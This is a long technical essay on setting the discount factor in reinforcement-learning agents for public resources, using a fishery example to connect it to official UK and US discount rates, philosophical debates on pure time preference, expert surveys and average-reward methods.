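If the fishery might close for good in any year, whatever the agent does, the designer can multiply the yearly factor by the probability p that it survives the year:

γ = [ p / (1+r) ]^Δt

Alternatively, the designer can include closure in the transition model as a state that yields nothing and that the process never leaves. Both methods give the same values, but the designer should use only one, because using both counts the risk of closure twice. Suppose the discount rate is 2% and the chance of closure is 1% a year. If closure is counted once, the yearly factor is 0.99/1.02, or about 0.971, and conserving is worth 170 million while depleting is worth 166 million. If the programmer has already built closure into the simulator and the economist has also included it in γ, the effective factor drops to about 0.961, and depleting is worth more than conserving,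 at 149 million compared with 128 million.

This error is hard to spot because each person's work is correct when read alone. One check is to set every reward in the model to 1 and compute the value of the starting state. With γ as the intended combined factor, the value should equal 1/(1−γ), or 34 in this example. If it is 25.6, the risk has been counted twice.

Risks that the agent can influence are better placed in the transition model because, as Dewanto and Gallagher pointed out, a uniform γ hides them. The same applies to endings whose value is not zero. A closed fishery, for example, may still leave a living stock that recovers and feeds people later, and a discount factor that treats closure as the end of all benefits would leave out that later food.

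The planned end of an agent's use is also no reason to discount people's welfare after that date. A city may plan to replace its reservoir software after ten years, but people will still drink from the reservoir. If the model has to stop at that date, it needs a final reward based on the condition of the reservoir at the end. Otherwise the agent has an incentive to drain it in year ten.

Official discount rates can include ending risk without this being obvious. Until October 2026, the UK's 3.5% rate included 1 percentage point for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom write that this covered existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions. A designer who used the 3.5% rate and also modelled obsolescence therefore counted some of that risk twice, with no way to tell how much. Freeman and Groom recommend moving obsolescence risk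 from the discount rate into the estimates of costs and benefits, which in an MDP means the transitions and rewards.

### Official rates in late 2026

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) is the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, and the Treasury updated it on 28 October 2026 to change its approach to discounting. As recently as February 2026, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* had set the rate at 3.5% in real terms, a figure that had stood since 2003. Its parts were

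0.5% (δ) + 1 × 2% (ηg) + 1% (catastrophic risk) = 3.5%

The University of York (2026), where Freeman works, reported in November that the government had lowered the headline rate to 3% and would review it every five years. The review had argued that 2% growth was out of date, since the figure described 1949 to 1999. Its own version of the Ramsey rule was

0.5% (δ) + 1.25 × 1.5% (ηg) − 0.5% (rare disasters) = 1.875%

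The new negative term reflects the chance of a severe economic slump. If people in the future might be much poorer, a guaranteed benefit for them is worth more today. Freeman and Groom compared 1.875% with bond yields, a survey and other countries' guidance, and settled on 2% for benefits without risk. They then added 1 percentage point because the benefits of a typical public project tend to be larger when the economy is doing well and people need them less.

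The old 1% term partly reflected the chance that benefits would never arrive, whereas the new 1% term is a premium for benefits that arrive mainly in good times. For projects that pay off mainly in bad times, such as preparations for a pandemic, Freeman and Groom recommend a premium of −0.5%, which gives a total of 1.5%.

| Part of the yearly rate | Put it in γ if | Leave it out if |
|---|---|---|
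| Pure time preference (δ) | later welfare is meant to count for less | δ is zero |
| Growth (ηg) | rewards are in money | rewards measure welfare, or are already scaled for income |
| Chance of ending | the model has no end state for this risk | the transitions already include it |
| Premium for economic risk | rewards are average amounts of money | the model simulates good and bad times and rewards measure welfare |

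For a designer who wants to follow British practice with welfare rewards, the closest figure is therefore the review's 0.5% for δ, not 3%. This gives a yearly factor of 0.995, and the designer would add any risk of ending separately. Subtracting a growth term from the 3% would not recover δ, because the final rate also reflects market and survey evidence. Freeman and Groom warn that the Ramsey rule "is not an accounting identity".

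The UK uses lower rates for benefits more than 30 years away, mainly because future growth is uncertain. HM Treasury gives the previous schedule, and the review recommended a new one.

| Years ahead | Rate before October 2026 | Rate recommended by the review |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 31 to 75 | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% |

The headline rate of 3% is confirmed. Treasury ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, so a designer should take the rates for later years from the current *Green Book*, not the review.

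The change reverses the decision in the fishery. Depletion brings an immediate gain of 95 million but loses 3 million a year. Over 125 years, those losses have a present value of about 89 million on the old schedule and 104 million on the one the review recommends, so an agent would empty the fishery under the old schedule and conserve it under the recommended one. It would also conserve the fishery at a flat 3%. The Treasury now plans to revisit the rate every five years, so the operators of a long-running agent should record which edition of the guidance they used and retrain the agent when the rate changes.

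Each rate in the schedule applies only to the years in its own row. Discounting a benefit 100 years away therefore means applying 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% for the next 45 and 2.25% for the last 25, which leaves 7.8% of its value. Applying 2.25% to the whole century would leave 10.8%. In an MDP, a declining schedule makes γ depend on the year, so the state has to include the year. The schedule must also run from a fixed starting year, because if the agent restarts it at every step, its plans can change merely because time has passed.

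The review recommends explicit welfare analysis for horizons beyond 125 years, because small errors in the rate compound into huge differences. It also recommends that the *Green Book* drop sensitivity tests on the discount rate and state one rate for each level of risk and each maturity. Projects that affect later generations would instead report their undiscounted costs and benefits year by year. This approach suits a finance ministry, which has the authority to choose a rate for everyone. A designer without that authority still needs the sweep over γ to find out whether the choice matters, but the undiscounted yearly figures are worth adding because they let people see who gains and who loses without accepting any discount rate.

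The main US guidance is Circular A-4, in which the Office of Management and Budget tells federal agencies how to analyse regulations. The 2003 version set a rate of 3% for effects on private consumption, based on the average real yield of ten-year government bonds over the previous 30 years. It also called for estimates at 7%, the approximate pre-tax return on private investment. Bond yields later fell, and the 2023 revision lowered the main rate to 2%. In Executive Order 14192 of January 2025, President Trump directed the Office to revoke that revision and reinstate the 2003 version. The fishery agent would conserve the fish stock at 2% or 3% and deplete it at 7%, so an analyst following the 2003 version would have to report two opposite answers.

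Small differences in the discount factor have large effects over a century. The Cato Institute gives the example of spending $10 trillion now to avoid $100 trillion in climate damage in 100 years. At a 2% discount rate, the damage has a present value of about $14 trillion, so the spending is worthwhile. At 3%, the present value is about $5 trillion, so the spending is not worthwhile. The yearly discount factors are 0.980 and 0.971, a difference that someone tuning an agent for performance would hardly notice.

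### Finding the rate behind an existing agent

A reader judging someone else's agent needs to know its γ, how much real time a step represents, the length of an episode, the unit of the rewards, and any reason given for the choice of γ. The reason is often the hardest to find because engineers usually treat γ as just another training setting.

Published discount factors mean little without the step length. The hourly factor of 0.999998 in *Economic Model Predictive Control* is very close to 1, but it amounts to an ordinary discount rate of 1.8% a year. The factors of 0.5 and 0.8 that Vrizzi and O'Neill used in their toy economy would correspond to 100% and 25% a year if each step stood for a year. No government discounts public benefits at rates close to these. The two factors may be good training settings, but it would be a mistake to read them as a judgment about how much future people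 matter.

Three hypothetical public agents, all with the common default of 0.99, show how much the other details matter.

| Agent | Step | Episode | Implied yearly rate | Weight of a reward at the end of the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts a patient's drugs | 4 hours | 3 days | over 10¹¹% | 0.83 |
| Releases water from a reservoir | 1 day | 10 years | 3,800% | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Sets tax rates | 1 year | 50 years | 1.0% | 0.61 |

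The hospital agent may do the least harm, despite having the most absurd yearly rate. All its rewards fall within three days, so discounting never reduces a reward by more than about 17%. A recovery on the first day still counts slightly more than one on the third, which the doctors may or may not want. If the final reward represents the years of life a patient gains, the designer also has to decide how to weigh those years against each other when calculating it, and the agent's γ plays no part in that decision.

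The same setting is a serious error for the reservoir. The effective horizon is 100 days, so the agent has little reason to store winter rain for the following summer and none to prepare for a drought in five years. At the UK's yearly rate of 3%, the reservoir's daily discount factor should be about 0.99992.

The tax agent's 1% is within the range that economists defend, though probably by accident. If its rewards are tax revenue, 1% is well below the official British and American rates, and the designer should explain why. If its rewards measure welfare, 1% is a rate of pure time preference, and it is twice the UK review's. The agent's episode also ends after 50 years, which leaves out about 60% of the total weight that a 1% annual rate gives to a steady benefit. Unless the designer adds a final reward for the state of the economy in year 50, this cut-off discounts later generations more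 than γ does.

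## Deciding which pure time preference can be defended

Forecasts can't determine pure time preference (δ), the rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. If the fishery's rewards are in money, η is 1 and consumption grows by 2% a year, the switching rate of 3.16% corresponds to a δ of about 1.14%. The agent conserves the stock if δ is below that value and depletes it if δ is above. Well-known economists have used values on both sides of 1.14%, from 0 to 2%, so the managers have to choose. If the same figures measured welfare, the agent would conserve the stock at every value in that range, so the managers wouldn't need to settle on one.

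### The case for zero

The usual argument for δ = 0 is that a given amount of welfare is equally valuable whoever has it, and that the date at which someone lives can't change that. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness". Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible", although he did it himself later in the same paper. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020) quote both men in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting* and explain that, at a rate of 2% a year, a life that starts 35 years from now counts for half as much as an identical life that starts today.

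Rejecting pure time preference doesn't require being a utilitarian. John Rawls, a leading critic of utilitarianism, rejected it. Simon Caney also rejects it, arguing that when people live doesn't change how deserving they are or how pressing their needs are.

The philosopher John Broome raises a problem of consistency. If δ is 1.5% and applies to the past as well as the future, a death a century ago was more than four times as bad as a death today, which is absurd. If δ applies only to the future, the verdict on the same trade-off depends on when one judges it. Greaves's survey *Discounting for climate change* gives the example of Ben, who discounts his future pleasures by 60% a day. On Monday he prefers one doughnut on Tuesday (worth 0.4 to him) to two on Wednesday (worth 0.32). By Wednesday he thinks two would have been better. But Greaves notes that Ben only regrets his choice afterwards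 and never tries to reverse it beforehand. An agent with a fixed γ also keeps to its plans, because it considers only future rewards. Broome's objection is therefore weaker against such an agent than against a planner whose discount rate declines.

The economist Tyler Cowen argues that a positive δ can conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose Sarah could live in this century or the next, her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else's welfare would change. The Pareto principle favours the later life, but at a δ of 1%, a century's delay cuts that life's weight to 37%, so it would have to be 2.7 times as good to be preferred. Few real decisions move a whole life by a century, so the conflict matters more for the theory than for managing a fishery.

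The economist Kenneth Arrow accepted that impartiality is attractive but denied that morality requires it. People may favour their friends and family over strangers, so perhaps the present generation may favour itself. Several philosophers reply that Arrow confuses the value of an outcome with the duty to bring it about. One can hold that future welfare is as valuable as present welfare and still deny that anyone must always produce the most value.

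That reply needs care when the decision-maker is a reinforcement learning agent, because the agent always tries to maximise whatever value the designer gives it. A person with an impartial view of value can stop at a reasonable sacrifice, but the agent stops only if its objective or constraints make it. A designer who finds the reply convincing can set δ to zero and limit what the agent may take from people in any one year. This limit openly protects people alive now, whereas a higher δ protects them by giving less weight to everyone born later.

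### The sacrifice that impartiality can demand

Arrow accepted a positive δ mainly because impartiality between generations could ruin the present one, an argument he credited to Koopmans. Koopmans's other argument, about ranking infinite streams of welfare, belongs with the discussion of Blackwell optimality. It gives little help in choosing a number because, as Greaves points out, a δ of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year would satisfy it.

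Suppose that only this year's people can invest, and that each pound they give up adds 3 pence a year to everyone's income forever. With δ = 0, each extra pound given up brings an infinite total gain for a finite loss, so giving up more is always better until almost nothing is left. A small δ makes the total gain finite, but the best sacrifice is still large. If everyone's income would otherwise be the same and η is 1, the best policy at δ = 0.1% is to give up 97% of this year's income to raise income in every later year by about 3%. At δ = 1.5%, the best sacrifice is 49%. Arrow calculated that under plausible assumptions, a society with zero δ would have to save at least two-thirds of its income, which he found unacceptable.

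The argument therefore needs three premises: that δ is zero, that people ought to maximise total welfare, and that no one should have to give up so much. Arrow rejected the first, and philosophers who separate value from duty reject the second. Other economists change the assumptions that make the required sacrifice so large. If η is 2, the first year's sacrifice at δ = 0.1% falls from 97% to 81%, because a pound matters more to people who have just become poor. Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz proved more generally that, under certain assumptions about technology, any efficient path on which consumption never falls is the best one for some utility function without discounting. Chichilnisky and colleagues warn that these assumptions seem to rule out a climate emergency, so the theorem may not apply in a case where the choice of δ matters a lot.

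The worry about sacrifice is more serious between generations than between rich and poor people today. Impartiality normally requires the rich to help the poor, but if incomes keep growing, saving means that poorer people help richer ones. A designer should check whether the problem involves a large sacrifice. Conserving the fishery costs its present users 95 million in the first year, and if that is 1% of their income, Arrow's objection hardly applies. If the catch is their only food, the objection is strong, and some of them may starve, which an average welfare figure may not show. Arrow himself wrote in 2007 that the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough not to depend on δ.

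### Special obligations to nearer generations

Most people think that parents may favour their own children over strangers. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, defends a positive δ by extending this view to other relatives. The next generation consists of our children, nieces and nephews, and each generation after it is less closely related to us. So we may give each generation less extra weight than the one before. Stern, whose own δ covers only the risk of extinction, called this the only ethical argument for a positive δ that has some traction.

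The philosopher Derek Parfit objected that special relationships make no difference when an action inflicts grave harm. Mogensen answers that they clearly seem to matter, since diverting a runaway trolley onto one person to save five is harder to justify if that person is your own child. This is persuasive about harming your own child, but less so as an argument that a distant descendant has a weaker claim against being poisoned than a near one.

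Parfit's other objection limits what kinship can justify. Kinship is a reason to care more about relatives than about strangers, so it can never justify caring less about a descendant than about a stranger alive today. A constant δ of 1.5% breaks this rule. After 500 years, one person alive now counts as much as 1,710 descendants. To justify that by kinship, we would also have to put one of our own people ahead of 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive. He suggests that, leaving aside the risk of extinction, the weight on descendants should probably never fall below 1/500. At a constant 1.5%, it does so after about 417 years.

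With a fixed γ below 1, the weight on future welfare eventually falls below any such floor, so kinship can't justify such a γ over an unlimited horizon. In the fishery, if the figures measure welfare and the process never ends, a yearly loss of 3 million at a weight of 1/500 adds 6,000 to the total loss every year. That sum grows without limit, so conservation is the better choice however steeply the managers discount the first few centuries. For the same reason, Mogensen concedes that kinship alone does not remove Arrow's worry about excessive sacrifice.

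Kinship gives citizens of rich countries no reason to prefer helping the present inhabitants of poor countries over the future ones, because they are mostly unrelated to both. Mogensen replies that in global climate policy the whole world community acts together, and everyone born later will be its descendant. He compares this to two mothers who see three people drowning, a child of each and a stranger, and can save two of them only by acting together. Neither mother has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save their own two children.

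Even if the kinship argument works for humanity as a whole, it doesn't work for most designers' clients. Villagers whose grandchildren will fish the same waters can appeal to kinship, but a company with shareholders on another continent can't. The argument also doesn't yield a particular rate of pure time preference, since Mogensen thinks morality permits much more partiality than it requires. Anyone who relies on kinship still has to say how much partiality they are claiming, and on whose behalf.

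### Discounting only for extinction

Stern and Hammond accept that everyone's welfare counts equally, but they point out that later generations may never exist. They therefore weight each generation's welfare by the probability that humanity survives long enough for it to exist. In the terms used so far, this means setting δ to zero and including a chance of ending, although economists often count that chance as part of δ.

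Chichilnisky and colleagues derive the weights from a thought experiment in which an impartial benefactor must choose a policy before learning which person they will become. With a finite population, an equal chance of being each person leads the benefactor to maximise average expected welfare. With infinitely many possible people, an equal chance is impossible, because equal probabilities would add to zero or infinity. The paper therefore gives each person the same chance conditional on their generation coming into existence. The benefactor then maximises the sum of every generation's welfare, weighted by the probability that the generation comes into existence.

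This method works only if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. With a constant population and an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the expected future is 1,000 years long. If the population grew by 0.2% a year forever, the growth would outweigh the risk, so the expected number of people would be infinite and the method would fail. The proof also assumes that welfare has an upper and a lower limit, and that human action has a negligible effect on the risk.

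This δ is the probability of extinction each year, so Stern's 0.1% implies about a 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century. A rate of 0.5% implies a 39% chance, and 1.5% implies 78%. A designer who defends 1.5% entirely as extinction risk must therefore believe that humanity probably won't last another hundred years. Most people would need some other justification as well for a rate much above 0.1%.

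An extinction risk that the agent can affect belongs in the transition model, as does the collapse of a fishery. If the discount rate instead included a fixed 0.1% for extinction risk, an agent that manages dangerous viruses would get no credit for making humanity safer.

### Stern, Nordhaus and observed interest rates

Sources disagree about Nordhaus's δ. Greaves lists 1% for his 2008 work and Mogensen gives 1.5%, the figure behind the 5.5% rate already mentioned. With yearly steps, the parameters have these effects:

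| | δ | η | Growth | Rate for money | Weight of welfare in 100 years | Weight of money in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Nordhaus, lower δ | 1.0% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 0.37 | 0.008 |
| Nordhaus, higher δ | 1.5% | 2 | 2.0% | 5.5% | 0.23 | 0.005 |

In the money version of the fishery, swapping Stern's and Nordhaus's values of δ would change neither decision. With Stern's growth rate and η, a δ of 1.5% gives a discount rate of 2.8%, and the agent still conserves the stock. With Nordhaus's growth rate and η, a δ of 0.1% gives a discount rate of 4.1%, and the agent still depletes the stock.

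Stern and Nordhaus also disagree about method. Stern takes a prescriptive approach, choosing δ and η on ethical grounds and calculating the discount rate from them. Nordhaus takes a descriptive approach, in which economists observe the rate in markets and choose δ and η to fit it. He cited real returns on capital of around 6%. Even if the true return were only 4%, he argued, Stern's growth rate and η would imply a δ of 2.7%, and keeping Stern's δ would require an η of 3.

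A good argument for the descriptive approach is that if other investments earn 6%, a project that earns 2% wastes money that could have done more for future people. In the fishery, the extra 95 million from depletion could go into a fund. At a return of 5%, the fund would pay 4.75 million a year, more than the 3 million a year that later fishers lose. It breaks even at a return of 3/95, or 3.16%, which is also the switching point.

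But this justifies depletion only if someone puts the money in the fund and pays the later fishers. If the present generation spends it, the later fishers lose 3 million a year and gain nothing. Greaves separates two comparisons that can be confused in this argument. A project may be better than consuming the money now and still be worse than another investment. A low ethical rate is the right test when comparing the project with consumption, and the market return matters when comparing it with other investments.

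*Philosophical origins of the social rate of discount in cost-benefit analysis* (Robinson, 1990) describes how economists came to separate these questions. They count the investment a project displaces as part of its cost, then discount using time preference alone. A designer can do the same by giving the agent an action that invests the money, with a realistic return and a rule for who receives the income, so that γ doesn't have to account for an investment that may never happen.

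Market rates also vary. Harberger and Jenkins (2026), in *Musings On The Social Discount Rate*, estimate rates from the productivity of capital that average about 8% for advanced countries and 10% for healthy developing ones. Freeman and Groom list inflation-adjusted British bond yields of around 2%. Someone still has to decide which return is relevant, and both come from imperfect markets. For example, a private investor's return leaves out the pollution that other people suffer, so it can exceed the return to society.

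### Why impatience about one's own life isn't enough

Defenders of a descriptive δ can also appeal to democracy. They can argue that governments should discount future welfare because their citizens do, and governments should follow their citizens' preferences. Nordhaus accused Stern's review of taking "the lofty vantage point of the world social planner". The economist Martin Weitzman called the review's approach paternalistic because it ignored the preferences people show in their everyday saving.

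*The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) estimates pure time preference and a measure related to η for 79,273 people in 76 countries. It finds that the variation between people greatly increases the estimated social cost of carbon, the damage done by an extra tonne of emissions. Anyone using such evidence to set a public rate still has to choose how to combine thousands of different answers.

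The larger problem is that someone's savings show only how they trade their own present against their own future. If Anna spends her pension at 40, she will be poor at 80, but if she empties a fishery, she makes other people poor without their agreement. Chichilnisky and colleagues similarly write that it is unclear why an individual's impatience should matter to ethics at all. How much people are willing to give up for later generations would be more relevant evidence than how they save for retirement.

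If citizens also discount the welfare of later generations, the dispute is about whom a government serves. The economist Stephen Marglin took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Another economist, Arthur Pigou, thought the state was also a trustee for the unborn and should protect natural resources from reckless use. The utilitarian tradition is closer to Pigou's view. Robinson shows that both Jeremy Bentham and David Hume regarded impatience as a weakness that government should correct. Hume wrote that nothing in human nature "causes more fatal errors in our conduct" than impatience.

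Marglin's view is hard to accept when an agent can impose large, irreversible losses on people who have no vote. If only present preferences mattered, the present generation could leave its successors a ruined fishery without doing anything wrong, provided most of its members preferred to.

### Equal generations and equal ages

Dismissing personal impatience creates a difficulty of its own, because generations overlap. Eden (2023), in *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate*, shows that three attractive principles conflict:

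- An extra pound is as valuable to an old person as to a young one.
- An extra pound is as valuable to tomorrow's old people as to today's.
- Policy respects people's own choices about when in life to consume.

Suppose consumption is constant, and that giving £1 to an old person today is as good as giving £M to a young one. Suppose also that the young person would accept £R later in place of each £1 now. Then £1 for today's old people is as good as £M for today's young, which is as good as £(R×M) for the same people when they are old. If s is the social discount rate for old people's consumption, it follows that

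1 + s = R × M

Treating the ages equally sets M to 1, and treating the generations equally sets s to 0. Doing both requires R = 1. But most people want some compensation for waiting, so their own R is above 1, and a policy with R = 1 would override their preferences.

If people discount their own future at 4% a year, η is 1 and generations count equally, the best policy gives an 80-year-old about a tenth of the consumption of a 20-year-old. This is because people are impatient and would choose to have more when young and less when old. The result depends heavily on η, and at η = 10 the older person gets 79% as much. Under weaker assumptions, Eden compares a market rate of 6% with a social rate of 1.5%, and reports that $6 for a 20-year-old is then better than $100 for an 80-year-old. The paper's formula gives about $7.40 at those rates, which hardly changes the conclusion.

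A designer can avoid the extreme result by discounting later generations at the same rate at which people discount their own lives, but this again treats generations unequally. The designer could instead give up the third principle and count every year of a person's life equally, whatever that person would choose. Many governments already override some impatience, for instance by subsidising pensions, and overriding it here seems better than leaving old people with a tenth of everyone else's income.

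This matters in practice for an agent that divides money between age groups as well as between years. Let δ be the rate between generations and ρ the rate at which people discount their own lives. Under Eden's standard model, the welfare of someone aged a in year t has the weight

[1/(1+δ)]^t × [(1+δ)/(1+ρ)]^a

The first part is the usual γ, and the designer has to build the second part into the reward. If the reward simply adds up the welfare of everyone alive, it omits the second part, and the designer has chosen to treat all ages equally. When δ = 0, this choice sets aside people's own impatience. It may well be the right choice, but readers can't tell from γ alone that the designer made it.

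### What economists and philosophers recommend

*Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed about 200 economists who had published on social discounting. Their most common answer for δ was zero and the median was 0.5%, but a minority who gave much higher values raised the mean to 1.1%. For the overall risk-free rate, answers ran from 0 to 10%, with a median of 2%. More than three-quarters of the economists found 2% acceptable, so they agreed much more on the overall rate than on its components.

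Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers.

| | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Experts identified | 627 | 46 |
| Replies | 197 | 29 |
| Number who gave a value for δ | 180 | 14 |
| Median δ | 0.5% | 0.075% |
| Median η | 1 | 1.25 |
| Median long-term rate | 2.0% | 2.4% |
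| Median weight on ethical rather than market considerations | 70% | 80% |

The philosophers' lower δ is statistically significant (p = 0.043), but it comes from only 14 people. About half of those who replied gave no numbers, and many were uncomfortable with reducing the question to a few parameters. One philosopher wrote that time has no moral significance in itself, while another thought it acceptable, and in many contexts required, to give more weight to people nearer to us. A third gave two values for η, 0 for wrongful harm to future generations and 1.5 for all other effects.

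In the climate model that Nesje and colleagues used, the two groups' median parameters lead to nearly the same policy, because the effects of the philosophers' lower δ and higher η nearly cancel out. The estimated social cost of carbon in 2020 is $219 per tonne with the philosophers' medians and $227 with the economists'. In the money version of the fishery, with growth at 2%, either group's medians lead to conserving the stock.

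However, no philosopher in the survey chose both median values, and three chose δ = 0 with η = 2. At 2% growth, those values give a discount rate of about 4%, so the agent would deplete the fishery even though it gives future welfare full weight. These three would presumably want to know whether later fishers will be richer before accepting that result.

*The discounting premium puzzle* reports another survey of economists, about how the discount rate should vary with a project's risk. Three-quarters recommended rates specific to each project. Their answers concern the premium for economic risk, so they give no reason to revise the figures for δ.

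A designer can use surveys like these to check whether a value is unusual. Many economists favour a δ of about 0.5%, while 5% would need an especially strong defence. But the surveys can't establish that the median is right, because experts can share a mistake and few of these experts had to live with the consequences of their answers.

### Who may choose, and what to record

A γ that a designer picked because it trains well isn't justified by impartiality, family ties, extinction risk or anybody's preferences. If the designer would change γ after switching to a better learning algorithm, they chose it to suit the algorithm, and any closeness to the economists' median is a coincidence.

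Arguing carefully for a δ doesn't give the designer the authority to impose it on other people. When Stern's review faced this complaint, Broome and other defenders made the good point that it was a contribution to public debate, which elected governments could accept or reject. A designer who enters a γ in a settings file can't make this defense, because the agent acts on that γ whether or not anyone has debated it.

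A client has a better claim to choose δ when it bears the consequences. A family that owns a forest and lives off it can decide how patient to be with its own income. A company with a ten-year fishing licence has a financial reason to prefer a high δ, but most of the people who would lose from that choice are outside the company. Its contract with the designer doesn't give it the right to decide how much those people matter.

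A regulator or ministry is usually best placed to set δ for a public resource. It has a legal mandate, it can apply the same rate to similar projects, and voters can hold it to account. Its advisers still need scrutiny. Nesje and colleagues note that economists have shaped official guidance almost on their own, although it isn't clear that they have any special expertise in intergenerational ethics. Drupp and colleagues describe a wider disagreement between those who want a more democratic process and those who want specialists to play an active part because the questions are complex.

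The affected public should have a say because its members live with the results, but consultation reaches only people alive now. If present fishers vote to deplete the fish stock, their vote can't show that later fishers would have agreed. A regulator can partly correct for this by appointing someone to represent later fishers and by publishing the undiscounted gains and losses in each period.

It would be sensible for the designer to calculate the switching points, specialists to test the arguments, and a public body to choose δ after hearing from the people affected. If no such body has chosen, the designer should say so and report what the agent would do at each seriously defended value. If those values lead to different irreversible actions, the agent shouldn't take any of them until someone with authority has decided.

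Whoever chooses should keep a record that an outsider can check. It should contain:

- the value of δ, and the growth, risk and step length used to convert it into γ;
- who chose it, when, and what gave them the authority;
- the argument for it, and the strongest objection they received;
- the values of δ at which the agent's policy would change;
- who gains and who loses in each period, before discounting;
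- the date or event that would reopen the decision.

For the money version of the fishery, part of the record might read: "The fisheries ministry set δ at 0.1% a year, to cover extinction risk only, after a public consultation. With η at 1 and growth at 2%, the yearly γ is 0.979. The agent conserves the stock at any δ below 1.14%. The licence holder argued for 1.5%, at which the agent would deplete the stock. The ministry rejected this because the argument relied on how investors treat their own money, and the people who would lose the fish are not the licence holder's investors."

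## Replacing discounting with average reward

A designer who sets δ to zero, measures rewards in welfare and sees no risk of the process ending has no reason to discount. Without discounting, both fishery policies have infinite totals, but the designer can still compare their average reward per step. Conserving averages 5 million a year, while the average for depleting falls towards 2 million. An agent that maximises average reward therefore conserves the stock, and the designer doesn't have to choose a discount factor.

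### Gain and bias

The average reward of a policy, also called its gain, is the limit of

(expected total reward over the first N steps) / N

as N grows. In many problems, one can also compute it from the policy's stationary distribution d, which gives the share of time that the agent spends in each state in the long run. If d describes where the agent is likely to be now, it also describes where the agent is likely to be one step later:

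d(s′) = sum over all states s of d(s) × P(s → s′)

The gain is then the sum of d(s) × r(s), where r(s) is the policy's expected reward in state s.

Suppose for the moment that managers can restock a depleted fishery in one year, at a net cost of 95 million. A policy that alternates between depleting and restocking spends half its time in each state, so its gain is 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 95 = 2.5 million a year. Conserving still has a gain of 5 million.

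To find the best policy, average-reward methods replace the discounted Bellman equation with

g + h(state) = the largest, over all actions, of [ reward now + expected h(next state) ]

Here g is the best gain and h is the bias, the total reward that a policy collects above or below its long-run average before it settles down. Adding the same constant to every h changes nothing, so we can set h(stocked) to 0. For the restockable fishery, the equations are

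- stocked: g = the larger of 5 and 100 + h(depleted)
- depleted: g + h(depleted) = the larger of 2 + h(depleted) and −95

The solution is g = 5 and h(depleted) = −100. A fishery that starts depleted ends up 100 million behind, because the managers pay 95 million to restock it and miss one year's 5 million.

Gain and bias also explain how discounted values change with γ. As Solms (2021) shows in *Comparing Discounted and Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, a policy's discounted value is gain/(1−γ) + bias, plus an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1. In the original fishery, where depletion is permanent, depleting has a gain of 2 and a bias of 98. The formula is exact here, so at γ = 0.99 the discounted value is 2/(1−0.99) + 98 = 298 million, as before. As γ approaches 1, the gain term grows without limit while the bias stays fixed, so a large enough γ always favours the policy with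 the higher gain.

### The argument that discounting gives no objective

Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that continuing tasks need average reward. They claim that discounting doesn't define a proper objective once a problem is too large to solve exactly.

Under the usual definition of discounted optimality, a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher discounted value from any state. This comparison only partly orders the policies, because one policy can be better from some states and worse from others. That doesn't matter in a small problem, where a table can list an action for every state, because Bellman and Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some policy is then best from every state. Large problems need function approximation, which uses a compact formula, such as a neural network, that can't represent every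 policy. The formula usually can't represent the optimal policy, and there may be no best policy among those it can represent.

Suppose a fleet fishes a northern ground one year and a southern ground the next. Its policy is too crude to tell the two apart, so it has to use the same net in both. A coarse net brings in 3 million in the north and nothing in the south, while a fine net brings in nothing in the north and 2 million in the south. At γ = 0.5, the values in millions are

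| | Discounted value, starting in the north | Discounted value, starting in the south | Average reward per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse net | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.5 |
| Fine net | 1.33 | 2.67 | 1.0 |

The coarse net is better from the north and the fine net is better from the south, so neither is optimal. Average reward gives each policy a single number, and the coarse net's is higher. The conflict disappears above γ = 2/3, where the coarse net is better from both grounds, so a designer patient enough to choose such a γ would not notice it.

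### Averaging discounted values over states

A designer could also get a single number by averaging a policy's discounted values over all states. If the weights come from the policy's stationary distribution, Naik and colleagues show that γ no longer affects the ranking. When d describes the agent's state at the start, it also describes it at every later step, so the expected reward at each step is the average reward r̄. The average discounted value is therefore

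r̄ + γr̄ + γ²r̄ + … = r̄/(1−γ)

The factor 1/(1−γ) is the same for every policy, so this measure ranks policies by average reward for any γ. In the fleet example, the coarse net's two discounted values average 1.5/0.5 = 3, and the fine net's average 1.0/0.5 = 2. The same argument works for any fixed weights on delay with a finite sum. It fails for hyperbolic discounting because the weights fall so slowly that their sum is infinite.

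Naik and colleagues use an example with two choices to show that an algorithm that maximises discounted value does not always maximise average reward. From the starting state, going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and going right gives a reward of 2 after a delay of five steps. If both paths lead back to the start in five steps and the reward of 2 arrives on the last step, going right averages 0.4 per step and going left averages 0.2.

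Common algorithms such as Q-learning are greedy. They estimate the discounted value of each action and choose the action with the highest value in the current state. Such an agent takes the right-hand path only if 2γ⁴ > 1, or γ is above about 0.84. At γ = 0.5, going left is worth 1.03 at the fork and going right is worth 0.13, so the agent always goes left. A greedy agent at the fork compares only the values there, whereas the stationary average also includes states further along the right-hand path, where the reward of 2 is only a step or two away. γ would be a harmless training setting for an algorithm that maximised the stationary average.

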